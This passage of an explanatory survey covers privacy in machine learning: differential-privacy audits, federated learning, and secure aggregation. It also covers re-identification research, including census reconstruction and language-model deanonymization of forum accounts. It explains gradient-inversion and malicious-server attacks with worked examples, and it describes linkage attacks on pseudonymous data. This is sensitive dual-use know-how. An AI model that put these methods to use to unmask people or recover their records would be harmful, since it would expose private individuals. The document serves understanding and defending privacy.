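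The traditional way to measure these rates is to train the model hundreds of times with and without a chosen record, called a *canary*. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to do it in a single run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin to decide whether to include each one, and later guesses the flips from the trained model. The auditor may skip the difficult ones. If training is ε-differentially private with a delta of 0, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being correct.

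Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. At 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least 76.1%, so epsilon is at least 1.16. When Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 4, the audit gave a lower limit of 1.8.

The single-run method takes less compute than traditional audits. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that the method's lower bounds on epsilon are valid but may stay well below the true value, whereas traditional audits approach the true value given enough runs and the right canary. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), single-run audits of models trained at epsilon 10 produced lower bounds of only about 0.7 to 1, and the results varied widely between runs.

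Stronger audits give little reason to think that the proofs greatly overstate the privacy risk. Modi and colleagues report that earlier researchers found lower bounds on epsilon within 30% of the proven value for DP-SGD, in some cases when the attacker saw only the final model. These audits used canaries chosen to be easy to detect, so ordinary records may be safer.

Modi and colleagues then changed DP-SGD to filter out unusual records during training. Audits of the new version gave an epsilon close to 0, although the proven limit on epsilon hadn't changed. Either the filter improves privacy or it removes the canaries that current audits depend on. Until someone finds out which, a developer can't treat a low audit result as a guarantee.

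Audits are more conclusive when they find a violation. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) examined software for a new training method that had seemed to outperform its rivals by a factor of 30, and found with 99.9999999% confidence that it didn't meet its stated guarantee. One common mistake is to average the gradients before clipping them, which lets a single record dominate the average. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) showed that the true epsilon of a program with this bug was over 35. Cebere and colleagues checked 12 open-source privacy libraries by comparing their internal calculations on neighbouring datasets, and found 13 violations.

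Auditors can also test for harm that the formal unit of protection doesn't cover. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, propose inserting the same canary several times to measure the risk to a secret that a small group shares. They also audit synthetic data, which some organizations publish in place of a model trained on real records, by training a second model on the synthetic text and testing that model for the canaries. They could identify many canaries this way and reconstruct some of them, using models trained mostly without differential privacy.

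### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy doesn't distinguish between common knowledge and a widely repeated secret. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially can't supply a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can usually supply one that appears in many. If a thousand people post a private person's address, the guarantee for each sequence does little to stop the model from learning it. To prevent that, the developer has to find the address and remove it before training.

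Differential privacy does not prevent conclusions about groups, such as the link between a rash and a disease. An insurer could apply that link to a patient whose record was never in the data, and the definition is designed to permit this.

Differential privacy also doesn't stop a rival from copying the model. The rival can train a student model on a private model's answers, just as it could with any other model's. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the student inherits the guarantee for the original training records, as long as the rival doesn't have those records too. The noise protects the people in the data even from someone who has every parameter, so Google could let anyone download VaultGemma without weakening the guarantee.

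## What privacy federated learning can guarantee

To train VaultGemma, Google had to gather all the training data on its own computers. Differential privacy protected the people in that data from anyone who later used the model, but not from Google. *Federated learning* is meant to avoid collecting the data at all. Many phones or hospitals train one shared model, and each sends changes to the model, called updates, instead of its records.

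### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. A central server runs the training in rounds:

1. The server picks a random group of devices, called clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own records, often for several passes.
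3. Each client sends its new parameters back.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to clients with more records, and starts the next round with the result.

If client k has nₖ records and ends up with parameters wₖ, and the group has n records in total, the new model is:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0. A clinic with 100 records changes it to 2.4 and a hospital with 300 records changes it to 1.6. The new value is 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.8.

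In the simplest version, each client takes one training step per round, which amounts to sending its gradient. Letting clients take many steps in each round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters because phones have slow and unreliable connections.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update usually contains much less information than the data behind it, and that the server can delete the update after use. They acknowledged that clients still have to trust the server to some extent. For example, if a model counts words, the nonzero entries in a phone's gradient correspond to exactly the words its owner has typed.

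### Reading a patient's record from a gradient

For some models, the server can recover a client's data with one division. Consider a single unit that computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from two inputs. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with z. By the chain rule, the gradient is g·x₁ for the first weight, g·x₂ for the second and g for the bias. As long as g isn't zero, dividing gives the inputs exactly:

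x₁ = (gradient for w₁) / (gradient for b), and x₂ = (gradient for w₂) / (gradient for b)

Suppose a clinic trains the nine-parameter classifier from the first section on one patient, who has a temperature of 39 degrees, has been ill for 3 days and has flu. The model gives cold 70.5%, flu 26.0% and pneumonia 3.5%. With the usual loss, g is the model's probability for each illness, minus 1 for the correct one. The clinic sends these nine numbers:

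| Illness | Temperature weight | Days weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 27.495 | 2.115 | 0.705 |
| Flu | −28.860 | −2.220 | −0.740 |
| Pneumonia | 1.365 | 0.105 | 0.035 |

In every row, dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 39 and 3. The server also learns the diagnosis, because only the correct illness has a negative bias gradient. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that gradients reveal the label this way for any classifier trained with this loss.

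The division also works inside larger networks. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister et al., 2020) proved that the gradients of a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input, reveal what went into that layer, whatever the rest of the network looks like. If every layer is fully connected, the server can work back to the original record.

Division no longer recovers a patient's record when a second patient is added. Suppose the second patient has a cold and a temperature of 37 degrees, has been ill for 5 days, and the model again gives flu a probability of 26.0%. The flu row of the summed gradient is then −19.24, −0.92 and −0.48. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 40.1 degrees and 1.9 days, which matches neither patient, so the server has to find the records another way.

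### Searching for data that fits

In *gradient inversion*, an attacker searches for made-up data that would have produced the gradient a client sent. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, began with a random input x′ and a random label y′, then repeatedly adjusted both to minimize:

‖gradient for (x′, y′) − gradient received‖²

Researchers have recovered small pictures almost perfectly from gradients. They also recovered nearly every word of three sentences from a conference website, using gradients from the language model BERT.

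The attack recovered at most eight pictures from one averaged gradient, under conditions that made recovery easier. The networks had random parameters, as at the very start of training, and the image network used smooth units instead of its original ReLUs.

Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on ordinary trained networks. A gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already handles an example, so they compared only directions:

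1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients + α × roughness of the image

The attack in "Inverting Gradients" searches for images whose gradients match a client's update, favouring smooth, natural-looking pictures. It recovered recognizable high-resolution photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network, though results varied greatly between photographs. A picture of two fish came out clearly, while a black swan left almost nothing usable. The attack could still recover several pictures when a client averaged its update over 100 of them.

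More realistic tests weakened these results. In 2021, Huang, Gupta and colleagues found that leading attacks assumed the server knew the labels and certain statistics about the client's batch, which clients don't have to share. The attacks did much worse without that knowledge. According to *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025), some researchers concluded that realistic training was still private because large batches, detailed images and complex models were hard to attack.

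That conclusion now looks too optimistic, because attackers have found ways to use the structure of the gradient instead of guessing. In a layer of ReLU units, each unit's gradient is a mixture of only the records in the batch that switch that unit on. An attacker can therefore look for records that explain all the mixtures, with few records contributing to each. The 2024 method SPEAR used this to recover batches of up to about 25 images exactly, and *SPEAR++* (2025) adapted techniques from the classical problem of dictionary learning to handle larger batches.

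In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) extended exact methods to convolutional layers, which are common in image models. For some layers, they needed fewer than 5% of the equations that researchers had thought necessary. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists further attacks on large batches and language models, and others that combine leaks from many rounds.

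*SPEAR++* nevertheless states that the conditions under which such attacks pose a realistic threat are poorly understood. A clinic that sends a gradient computed from one patient's data is clearly exposed. A phone that trains for several passes on hundreds of messages is a much harder target, but nobody has proved that its messages are safe.

### Servers that alter the model

All these attacks assume an *honest-but-curious* server, which runs the training correctly but studies what it receives. A dishonest server can attack more effectively because it chooses the model that clients train.

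In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues described a server that adds a layer whose units all measure the same thing but switch on at different levels. Suppose one unit switches on for patients above 38 degrees and another for patients above 39.5. A hospital trains on two patients, one with a temperature of 39 who has been ill for 3 days, and one with a temperature of 40 who has been ill for 5. If g is 2 for the first patient and 1 for the second, the server receives:

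| | Temperature weight | Days weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that switches on above 38 | 118 | 11 | 3 |
| Unit that switches on above 39.5 | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Difference | 78 | 6 | 2 |

Only the first patient falls between the two levels, so the difference comes from that patient alone. Dividing it by 2 gives 39 and 3. With enough units, the server can separate many records in a large batch.

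In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues got a similar effect the same year without adding a layer. They changed the model's existing weights so that many units responded to only one record in a batch. They recovered more than half of the photographs perfectly from batches of 100.

A client could look for such tampering. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that these attacks can't be both highly effective and well hidden, particularly when clients take several training steps before replying, and that basic monitoring often detects them. This is reassuring for a hospital that runs its own software but helps a phone owner less, since the company that runs the server usually also writes the app that would do the monitoring.

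### Adding up updates without seeing them

The server needs only the total of the clients' updates, so clients can hide their individual ones. *Secure aggregation* does this by adding random numbers to the updates that cancel out in the total. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed a version for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

Take three clients, A, B and C, with the values 12, 30 and 5. Each pair agrees on a random number, or mask, that the server doesn't know. A and B choose 47, A and C choose 81, and B and C choose 26. In each pair, one client adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Totals wrap around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock:

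| Client | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 47 + 81 | 40 |
| B | 30 | − 47 + 26 | 9 |
| C | 5 | − 81 − 26 | 98 |
| Total | 47 | 0 | 147, which wraps to 47 |

The server gets the correct total but can infer nothing about A's value from the 40 that A sends, because for any value there is some choice of masks that would produce 40.

A real update may contain millions of numbers, so each pair of phones agrees on a short secret seed, which both phones expand into the same long list of random-looking masks. They agree on the seed by exchanging messages through the server, which can't work out the seed from those messages.

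Phones often lose their connection. If C disconnects before sending its number, the server gets 40 + 9 = 49 instead of the correct 42, because C's masks no longer cancel. Each phone therefore splits its secret key among the others beforehand, so that a set number of them, t, can rebuild the key and remove the leftover masks.

But if C's message was only late, the server could rebuild C's masks and then read C's value. To prevent this, each phone adds another mask of its own and splits that mask's seed among the others too. The others will help the server remove either a phone's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

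With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers per update, each phone had to send and receive 1.73 times as much data as it would have without protection. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 numbers each, the server's work took 2 seconds when no clients lost their connection and 143 seconds when 30% did. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each phone shares masks with only a few others, so the server's workload grows much more slowly as more phones join.

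Bonawitz and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a server working alone learns only a total covering at least t clients, provided t is more than half of all clients. If just under a third of the clients secretly help the server, t must be more than two-thirds of all clients. Even excluding the helpers, the clients in the total then make up at least a third of all clients.

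### What the total still reveals

Totals can also reveal private information. If the model counts words, the server learns that someone in the group typed a rare surname, though not who. The altered model in the temperature example also works on totals, because the two patients can come from the same hospital or different ones. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a server could extract information about the general distribution of clients' data from summed gradients.

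Small groups get little protection. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total and obtain the other's. With three, any two can work together to obtain the third's in the same way.

The server can also work out one participant's value by comparing totals. If it collects 47 from A, B and C, then 42 from A and B alone, C's value must be 5, provided A's and B's values haven't changed. Updates normally change from round to round because the model changes, but a dishonest server could try to prevent this by sending out the same model twice.

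The proof also assumes that the clients are real. A server that invents 999 phones and adds one real phone can subtract the fake updates from the total to recover the real phone's update. Bonawitz and colleagues propose an independent registry of clients' keys, so that each phone can verify the others' identities. The registry offers little protection if the company can easily register fake phones.

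Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, 2021) found that a server can isolate a client's gradient even when all the clients are real. The server sends the target a normal model and sends the other clients a model whose units stay switched off. The relevant part of the other clients' gradients is then zero, so that part of the total contains only the target's gradient. Clients can prevent this by checking that they all received the same model.

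### Who adds the noise

Hiding individual updates doesn't limit what their total or the trained model reveals, so developers combine federated learning with differential privacy, which specifies how much protection the added noise gives. Choosing the noise by trial and error can reduce accuracy without stopping an attack. When Zhu and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.001 to the gradients, the image model's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.3% and their attack still worked. A variance of 0.01 stopped the attack but cut accuracy to 45.3%. With differential privacy, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on who adds the noise.

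A trusted server can add Laplace noise to an average of n people's numbers, as in the hospital example in the previous section. For numbers between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/(εn).

If people don't trust the server, each person's device can add noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to its own number before sending it. This is *local* differential privacy. The variances of n independent noises add up, giving the total a standard deviation of √(2n)/ε and the average an error of:

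√2 / (ε√n)

With an epsilon of 1, the typical errors are:

| People | Trusted server adds noise | Each device adds its own |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000014 | 0.0014 |

When participants add noise locally, it takes a million of them to match the accuracy a trusted server achieves with a thousand. Local noise suits simple statistics about very large groups, but it usually prevents a large model from training well.

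In *distributed* differential privacy, the devices produce the noise jointly. If the total needs Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, each of the n devices adds independent noise with standard deviation σ/√n, and secure aggregation then sums the results. The noise in the total has standard deviation σ, so the average is about as accurate as with a trusted server, with an error of order 1/(εn). Secure aggregation is essential because each device's noise is far too small to protect its data.

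Each device's privacy now depends on the noise that other devices add. If half of the devices fail to add noise, the total has only 71% of the intended amount. If the server fakes 99% of the devices, the total has only 10%. Each device can add extra noise to cover some failures, but not an unlimited number of fakes. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how Google applied distributed noise to Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select.

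Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* that joint noise matches a trusted server for sums but not for some harder calculations, and that each device can contribute only what its own processor can compute.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses small language models to suggest words. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported training more than twenty of these models on what people typed, with a trusted server adding the noise needed for differential privacy. The models had between 2.4 million and 6.4 million parameters and were first trained on public web pages.

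The best guarantees for DP-SGD, the method in the previous section, require the developer to choose participants at random. Google can't do that, because phones are available only when they are charging and on a suitable connection. It instead used DP-FTRL, an algorithm that adds noise to the running total of all updates and reuses much of that noise from one round to the next, so errors build up slowly. The guarantee depends on how many rounds each phone joins and how far apart those rounds are, so a timer on each phone kept it from rejoining for two to six days in most cases. Each round used at least 6,500 phones.

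Google measured privacy with a number called rho, which is easier to add up over many rounds than epsilon. A standard conversion is:

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Xu and colleagues used a tighter conversion for the launched models. With a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, epsilon ranged from 4.49 to 13.69. The strongest guarantee was for a US English model with about 15 million available phones, and the weakest was for Portuguese in Portugal, with about 830,000. A larger population allows a stronger guarantee because each phone can take part less often.

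The guarantee covers everything a phone contributes, which is much more than the 1,024 tokens that VaultGemma's guarantee protects. But by the membership bound in the previous section, a perfectly placed attacker could still identify up to 89% of participating phones at a 1% false-positive rate when epsilon is 4.49, and an epsilon of 13.69 sets no useful limit. These epsilon values also exclude the privacy loss from trying different training settings.

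Differential privacy did little to reduce Gboard's usefulness. People picked the US English model's suggestions 0.3% less often than those of a model without differential privacy, and its predictions were 0.15% more accurate. The German model was 12.5% more accurate, but it was compared with an older and simpler kind of model.

Users had to trust Google to add the noise. Two models, for US English and Spanish in Spain, were also trained with secure aggregation, so the server received only the sum of users' model updates. It still received those sums before adding noise, and secure aggregation made training noticeably slower.

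### Moving the data into trusted hardware

In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Google researchers Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) described this need for trust as a major unsolved problem, because a company had to either add excessive noise on every device or ask users to trust its server. They proposed using a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to look into. The computer's chip can also prove to outsiders which program is running there.

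Google first used the design in Gboard to discover new words, in over 900 languages according to InfoQ (2025). Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, then extended it to training models:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, including the limit on privacy loss that the program enforces.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its data and ties the encryption to that program.
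3. A key service, which runs in protected hardware too, releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running the published program.
4. The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only the noisy results.

The phones now upload their training data, in encrypted form, instead of updates. This would not have counted as federated learning under the 2016 description, in which the data never leaves the device. Google's current definition instead requires that devices control which programs may use their data. One can reasonably object that the same name now covers a very different arrangement, but the new system lets outsiders check what the server does with the phones' uploads, which the old one did not.

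Having all the data available before training begins also lets the program space out each phone's contributions evenly:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones used for a Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million, collected in about 6 days |
| Most rounds one phone joined, English model | 8 | 3 |
| Noise needed for the same guarantee, English model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Rho of the English models compared in live use | 0.641 | 0.215 |
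| Time to train those models | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with either model. Daly and colleagues describe the new model's privacy budget as three times smaller, which is true of rho. With a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, the conversion above gives a smaller improvement in epsilon, from 8.3 to about 4.7. The largest model they had trained this way had 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

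Few phone owners can read the published program, so they depend on independent experts to check it thoroughly. Google can also supply some settings and data-processing steps privately, and the experts have to confirm that these can't weaken the guarantee.

The protected hardware can leak too. Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google examined a version that counts users in different categories. They found that an insider could fill the count with fake users and watch the length of an encrypted message. The message was 190 bytes if a real user belonged to a category already in the count and 217 bytes if the user added a new one. The team fixed this by padding messages to random lengths, and designed a similar fix for leaks through memory use. Leaks through the timing of messages and the pattern of memory access remain open problems.

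*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system that uses encryption as well as protected hardware. Phones encrypt their values so that the server can add them up without decrypting them individually, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. Even someone who broke into the protected hardware would not find individual values there. Google is introducing the system to measure how well Android's safety features work. It can't yet run an arbitrary training program.

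### Who has to be trusted

Every participating phone receives a copy of the model, and outsiders may be able to query it. Anyone with either kind of access can try the membership and extraction attacks described earlier. Only the arrangements that include differential privacy limit what those attacks can reveal about any one device.

| Arrangement | Who must be trusted | What it guarantees | What remains possible | Queries by outsiders |
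|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging alone | The server | Raw records stay on the device | The server reconstructs records from updates | Can extract memorized data |
| With secure aggregation | Enough honest clients, and whoever confirms that they are real | The server sees only a total | The total leaks, especially for small groups or altered models | Can extract memorized data |
| With noise from the server | The server | A limit on what the model reveals about each device | The server reads individual updates | Limited by epsilon |
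| With secure aggregation and noise from the server | The server to add the noise, and enough honest clients | The server sees only totals, and the model has a privacy limit | The server studies totals before adding noise | Limited by epsilon |
| With noise from each device | The device's own software | A limit that also applies to the server | Poor accuracy, or an epsilon too large to mean much | Limited by epsilon |
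| With joint noise and secure aggregation | Enough honest clients to hide each update and supply the noise | The server sees only a noisy total | Fake clients remove most of the noise | Limited by epsilon |
| Trusted hardware with noise | The chip maker and the people who check the program | Only the published program can use the data, within a stated limit | Hardware leaks and mistakes in the program | Limited by epsilon |

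## Privacy on the internet as personal data accumulates

Federated learning and differential privacy can limit what one model reveals about a person. But most people have also left records with shops, phone companies, employers and websites, and someone who combines those records may be able to learn private information about a person without using a model.

This data can be thought of as a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact. Adding rows makes it easier to publish statistics privately, because the noise needed to hide one person in an average shrinks as the number of people grows. But each row becomes more distinctive with more columns, which makes it easier to identify the person. The internet adds both, and a few extra columns can harm privacy more than many extra rows help it.

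### How many facts identify one person

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one *bit* of information if it halves the number of people who could be the one you are looking for. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to identify one person among the 8 billion alive. A fact that is true of a fraction p of people carries log₂(1/p) bits, so unusual facts carry more.

Suppose someone is looking for a woman born on 12 March 1984 who lives in a town of 10,000 people:

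| Fact | Share of people it fits | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 800,000 | 19.6 | 10,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| Was born in 1984 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 63 |
| Was born on 12 March | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 0.17 |

The total is 35.4 bits. On average, only 0.17 other residents would fit all four facts, so she has about an 84% chance of being the only one. This assumes that residents' ages are spread evenly over 80 years and that the facts are independent, since otherwise their bits can't simply be added. For example, if you know that someone lives in Osaka, learning that they speak Japanese adds almost no information.

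### Matching records to names

In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released insurance records for 135,000 patients without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the state governor's record by matching birth date, ZIP code and sex with a voter list that cost $20 (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011, *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*). She later estimated that the combination of those three facts was unique for 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got 63%. To identify the person behind a unique record, an attacker still needs a second source that includes the name.

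Sweeney's attack used the kind of facts that appear on official forms. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that almost any facts can identify a person if there are enough of them. Netflix had published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. The researchers scored every record by how well it matched what an attacker might know about one subscriber, giving more weight to obscure films. They accepted the best match only if it scored clearly higher than the second best.

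An attacker who knew eight of a Netflix subscriber's ratings could identify their record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of subscribers, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. These figures assume the attacker already has the ratings. To show that this was realistic, researchers matched some Netflix records to public reviews on the film website IMDb and found signs of the reviewers' political views.

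They also proved a theorem that explains why so few facts are needed. Suppose the attacker knows m facts chosen at random from a person's record, and each fact fits a given wrong record with probability at most q. Among N records, the expected number of wrong ones that fit every fact is at most:

N × qᵐ

If each fact an attacker knows has an independent 10% chance of matching an unrelated person's record, then eight facts would all match an average of only 0.005 unrelated records among the 480,189 that Netflix published. If Netflix had published ten times as many records, the attacker would have needed only one more fact to do equally well.

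Narayanan and Shmatikov pointed out that the loss of anonymity lasts. If someone links a woman's name to her Netflix record, she can't safely discuss the same films under a new pseudonym, because anyone with a copy of the data can connect the pseudonym to her.

Location data is even more distinctive. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records included the hour of each call or message and the nearest antenna. Four random pairs of hour and antenna were enough to single out 95% of the people.

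### Hiding in a larger crowd

A method that identifies nearly everyone in a small study may fail on a whole country. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, worked out how to predict the decline. They measure success by κ, the share of people an attacker would identify correctly. If three people look identical in the data, a guess among them is right a third of the time, so for n people:

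κ = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1 / (number of people who look like person i, including person i)

In a group of five where two people are unique and the other three look alike, κ is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) / 5, or 60%.

The model uses two numbers, the average information in the facts and how unevenly it is spread, to predict what share of people a method will identify. The average alone is misleading because a dataset can mix people with very common facts and people with very rare ones. If a method identifies 99% of 100 people and 80% of 1,000, the model predicts it will identify about 21% of 10,000. In tests on 476 sets of results, the model's typical error was 5.1 percentage points when predicting for a group ten times as large.

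As a population grows, the share of people who can be re-identified falls faster for some kinds of data than for others. According to *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018), five randomly chosen phone apps identified 46% of people in a group of 1 million but 32% in a group of 3.5 million. The share falls much less for location data. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that among 20 million people, four location points would still single out at least 73%, and five points at least 90%.

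### Lower rates in practice

El Emam and colleagues doubted that the famous attacks showed much about properly protected data. They found 14 published attacks that had actually identified people. The average success rate was 26%, but most of the studies were small, and the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 5% to 48%. Only two of the 14 datasets met an existing standard for removing identifying details. One of those held health data, and the attack on it identified 0.013% of the records.

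The US health-privacy standard requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail. It allows only the year of birth and the first three digits of a ZIP code, provided those digits cover more than 20,000 people. In an area of 20,000, about 125 people would share a given sex and year of birth, so Sweeney's method would produce a long list of possible matches instead of one name.

This is good evidence that removing details works against attacks that rely on them, but it comes from a single dataset. The researchers also had a financial interest in the result. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that they all did paid consulting on de-identification and that El Emam had founded a company in the field. The standard also leaves most of the other columns unchanged, and a long list of diagnoses and prescriptions could be as distinctive as a list of films.

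### What language models add

Until recently, attackers needed either structured data or a patient investigator to uncover personal details. Forum posts were hard to search for clues, so a pseudonym gave people reasonable protection. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments from Reddit and asked them to infer the writers' location, age, income and other traits. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The clues can be as slight as a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", which probably means the writer drives in Melbourne.

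A trait isn't a name, but each one adds bits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the rest of the work. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model summarizes what each account's posts reveal about its owner.
2. A search program finds the accounts with the most similar summaries.
3. A stronger language model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
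4. The system estimates how sure it is and reports only the matches above a chosen level.

The table shows how many people it found when 99% of its reported matches were correct, compared with a version of the Netflix method:

| Task | Accounts searched | Netflix method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
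| Match one person's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match one person's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 0% | about a third |

Matching users across the film forums was hard because they mentioned an average of only 2.5 of the same films in both places. Users with more films in common were still easier to identify, even though the films were mentioned in conversation. When Lermen and colleagues accepted a 10% error rate, they identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

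The researchers also gave an AI agent access to the web and asked it to name the people behind 338 Hacker News accounts, after removing names and links from the profiles. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, at $1 to $4 per person. They separately tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It appeared to identify 9 of 33, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

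These success rates are probably too high for people who take care to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had openly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what they wrote. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they express too little doubt about some of their predictions. They extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale to estimate that their system would find about 45% of people among a million accounts, with 90% of matches correct. Rocher and colleagues had tested that kind of line on other identification methods and found that it could greatly overestimate or underestimate success.

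Lermen and colleagues also report that one version would find 9% of the people who could be found, with 90% of matches correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To achieve that, it would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The test included only about 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure an error that rare.

The main finding doesn't depend on those predictions. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, but the models make it affordable to look for them in thousands of accounts. AI companies could try to block such requests, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic because each step looks like ordinary summarizing or searching.

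### Rebuilding the data from statistics

Publishing only totals, with no individual records to match, fails to protect privacy if an organization publishes too many totals too accurately. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003.

Suppose a clinic publishes three counts about Ana, Ben and Cara:

- two of the three have flu
- one of Ana and Ben has flu
- one of Ben and Cara has flu

Each count covers at least two people. But subtracting the second count from the first shows that Cara has flu, and subtracting the third from the first shows that Ana does, so Ben doesn't. If each count might be wrong by one, the attacker can no longer tell who has flu, because the counts would also fit a clinic where only Ben has it.

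Dinur and Nissim's first result covers the extreme case, in which an attacker can get a count of flu cases for every possible group of people, each wrong by at most E. The attacker finds any list of diagnoses that fits all the counts to within E. If the list marks k people who have flu as healthy, the true count for that group is k and the list's count is 0. Both are within E of the published count, so k is at most 2E. The same bound applies to healthy people marked as having flu, so the list has at most 4E mistakes in total.

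Counting every possible group is impractical, since even 50 people form over a quadrillion groups. Their second result needs only about n(log n)² random groups for n people. If the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover nearly everyone's answer with a manageable amount of computing. A publisher therefore has to release fewer statistics or accept larger errors. Having more people also helps here, because an error of √n is 10% of a group of 100 but only 0.1% of a group of a million.

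### The dispute over the US Census

The Census Bureau tested the privacy of its own statistics from the 2010 Census. It had published more than 150 billion of them, many for single blocks, some with only one resident. It had swapped some households' locations to protect them, and assumed that combining people's data into totals would provide the remaining protection.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to recover five facts about each person: block, sex, age, race and whether they were Hispanic. They took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and had a computer search for individual records that would add up to all the published totals. The tables contained about 5 billion independent statistics, or 16 for each person in the country.

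In 70% of inhabited census blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fitted the published tables when ages were grouped into 38 ranges. An outsider could confirm this from public data alone. The records exactly matched the Census Bureau's confidential file, although some records in that file had already been swapped to protect privacy.

The team then tried to attach names. They matched the records to lists of people's names, addresses, sexes and ages, and checked whether the race and ethnicity were right. They compared this with simply guessing the most common answer in each block:

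| Method | Correct, using commercial lists from around 2010 | Correct, using accurate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |

Critics cited this comparison because guessing did about as well as the attack. Abowd and colleagues replied that the average hides the people at risk. If nine of a block's ten residents are white, guessing "white" is usually right and reveals nothing private, so the privacy risk falls on the tenth. They identified 3.4 million people who differed in race or ethnicity from most of their neighbours and were the only person of their sex and age range in the block. In the exactly reconstructed blocks, the attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of such people 95% of the time. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for them, so the information must have come from their own census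 forms.

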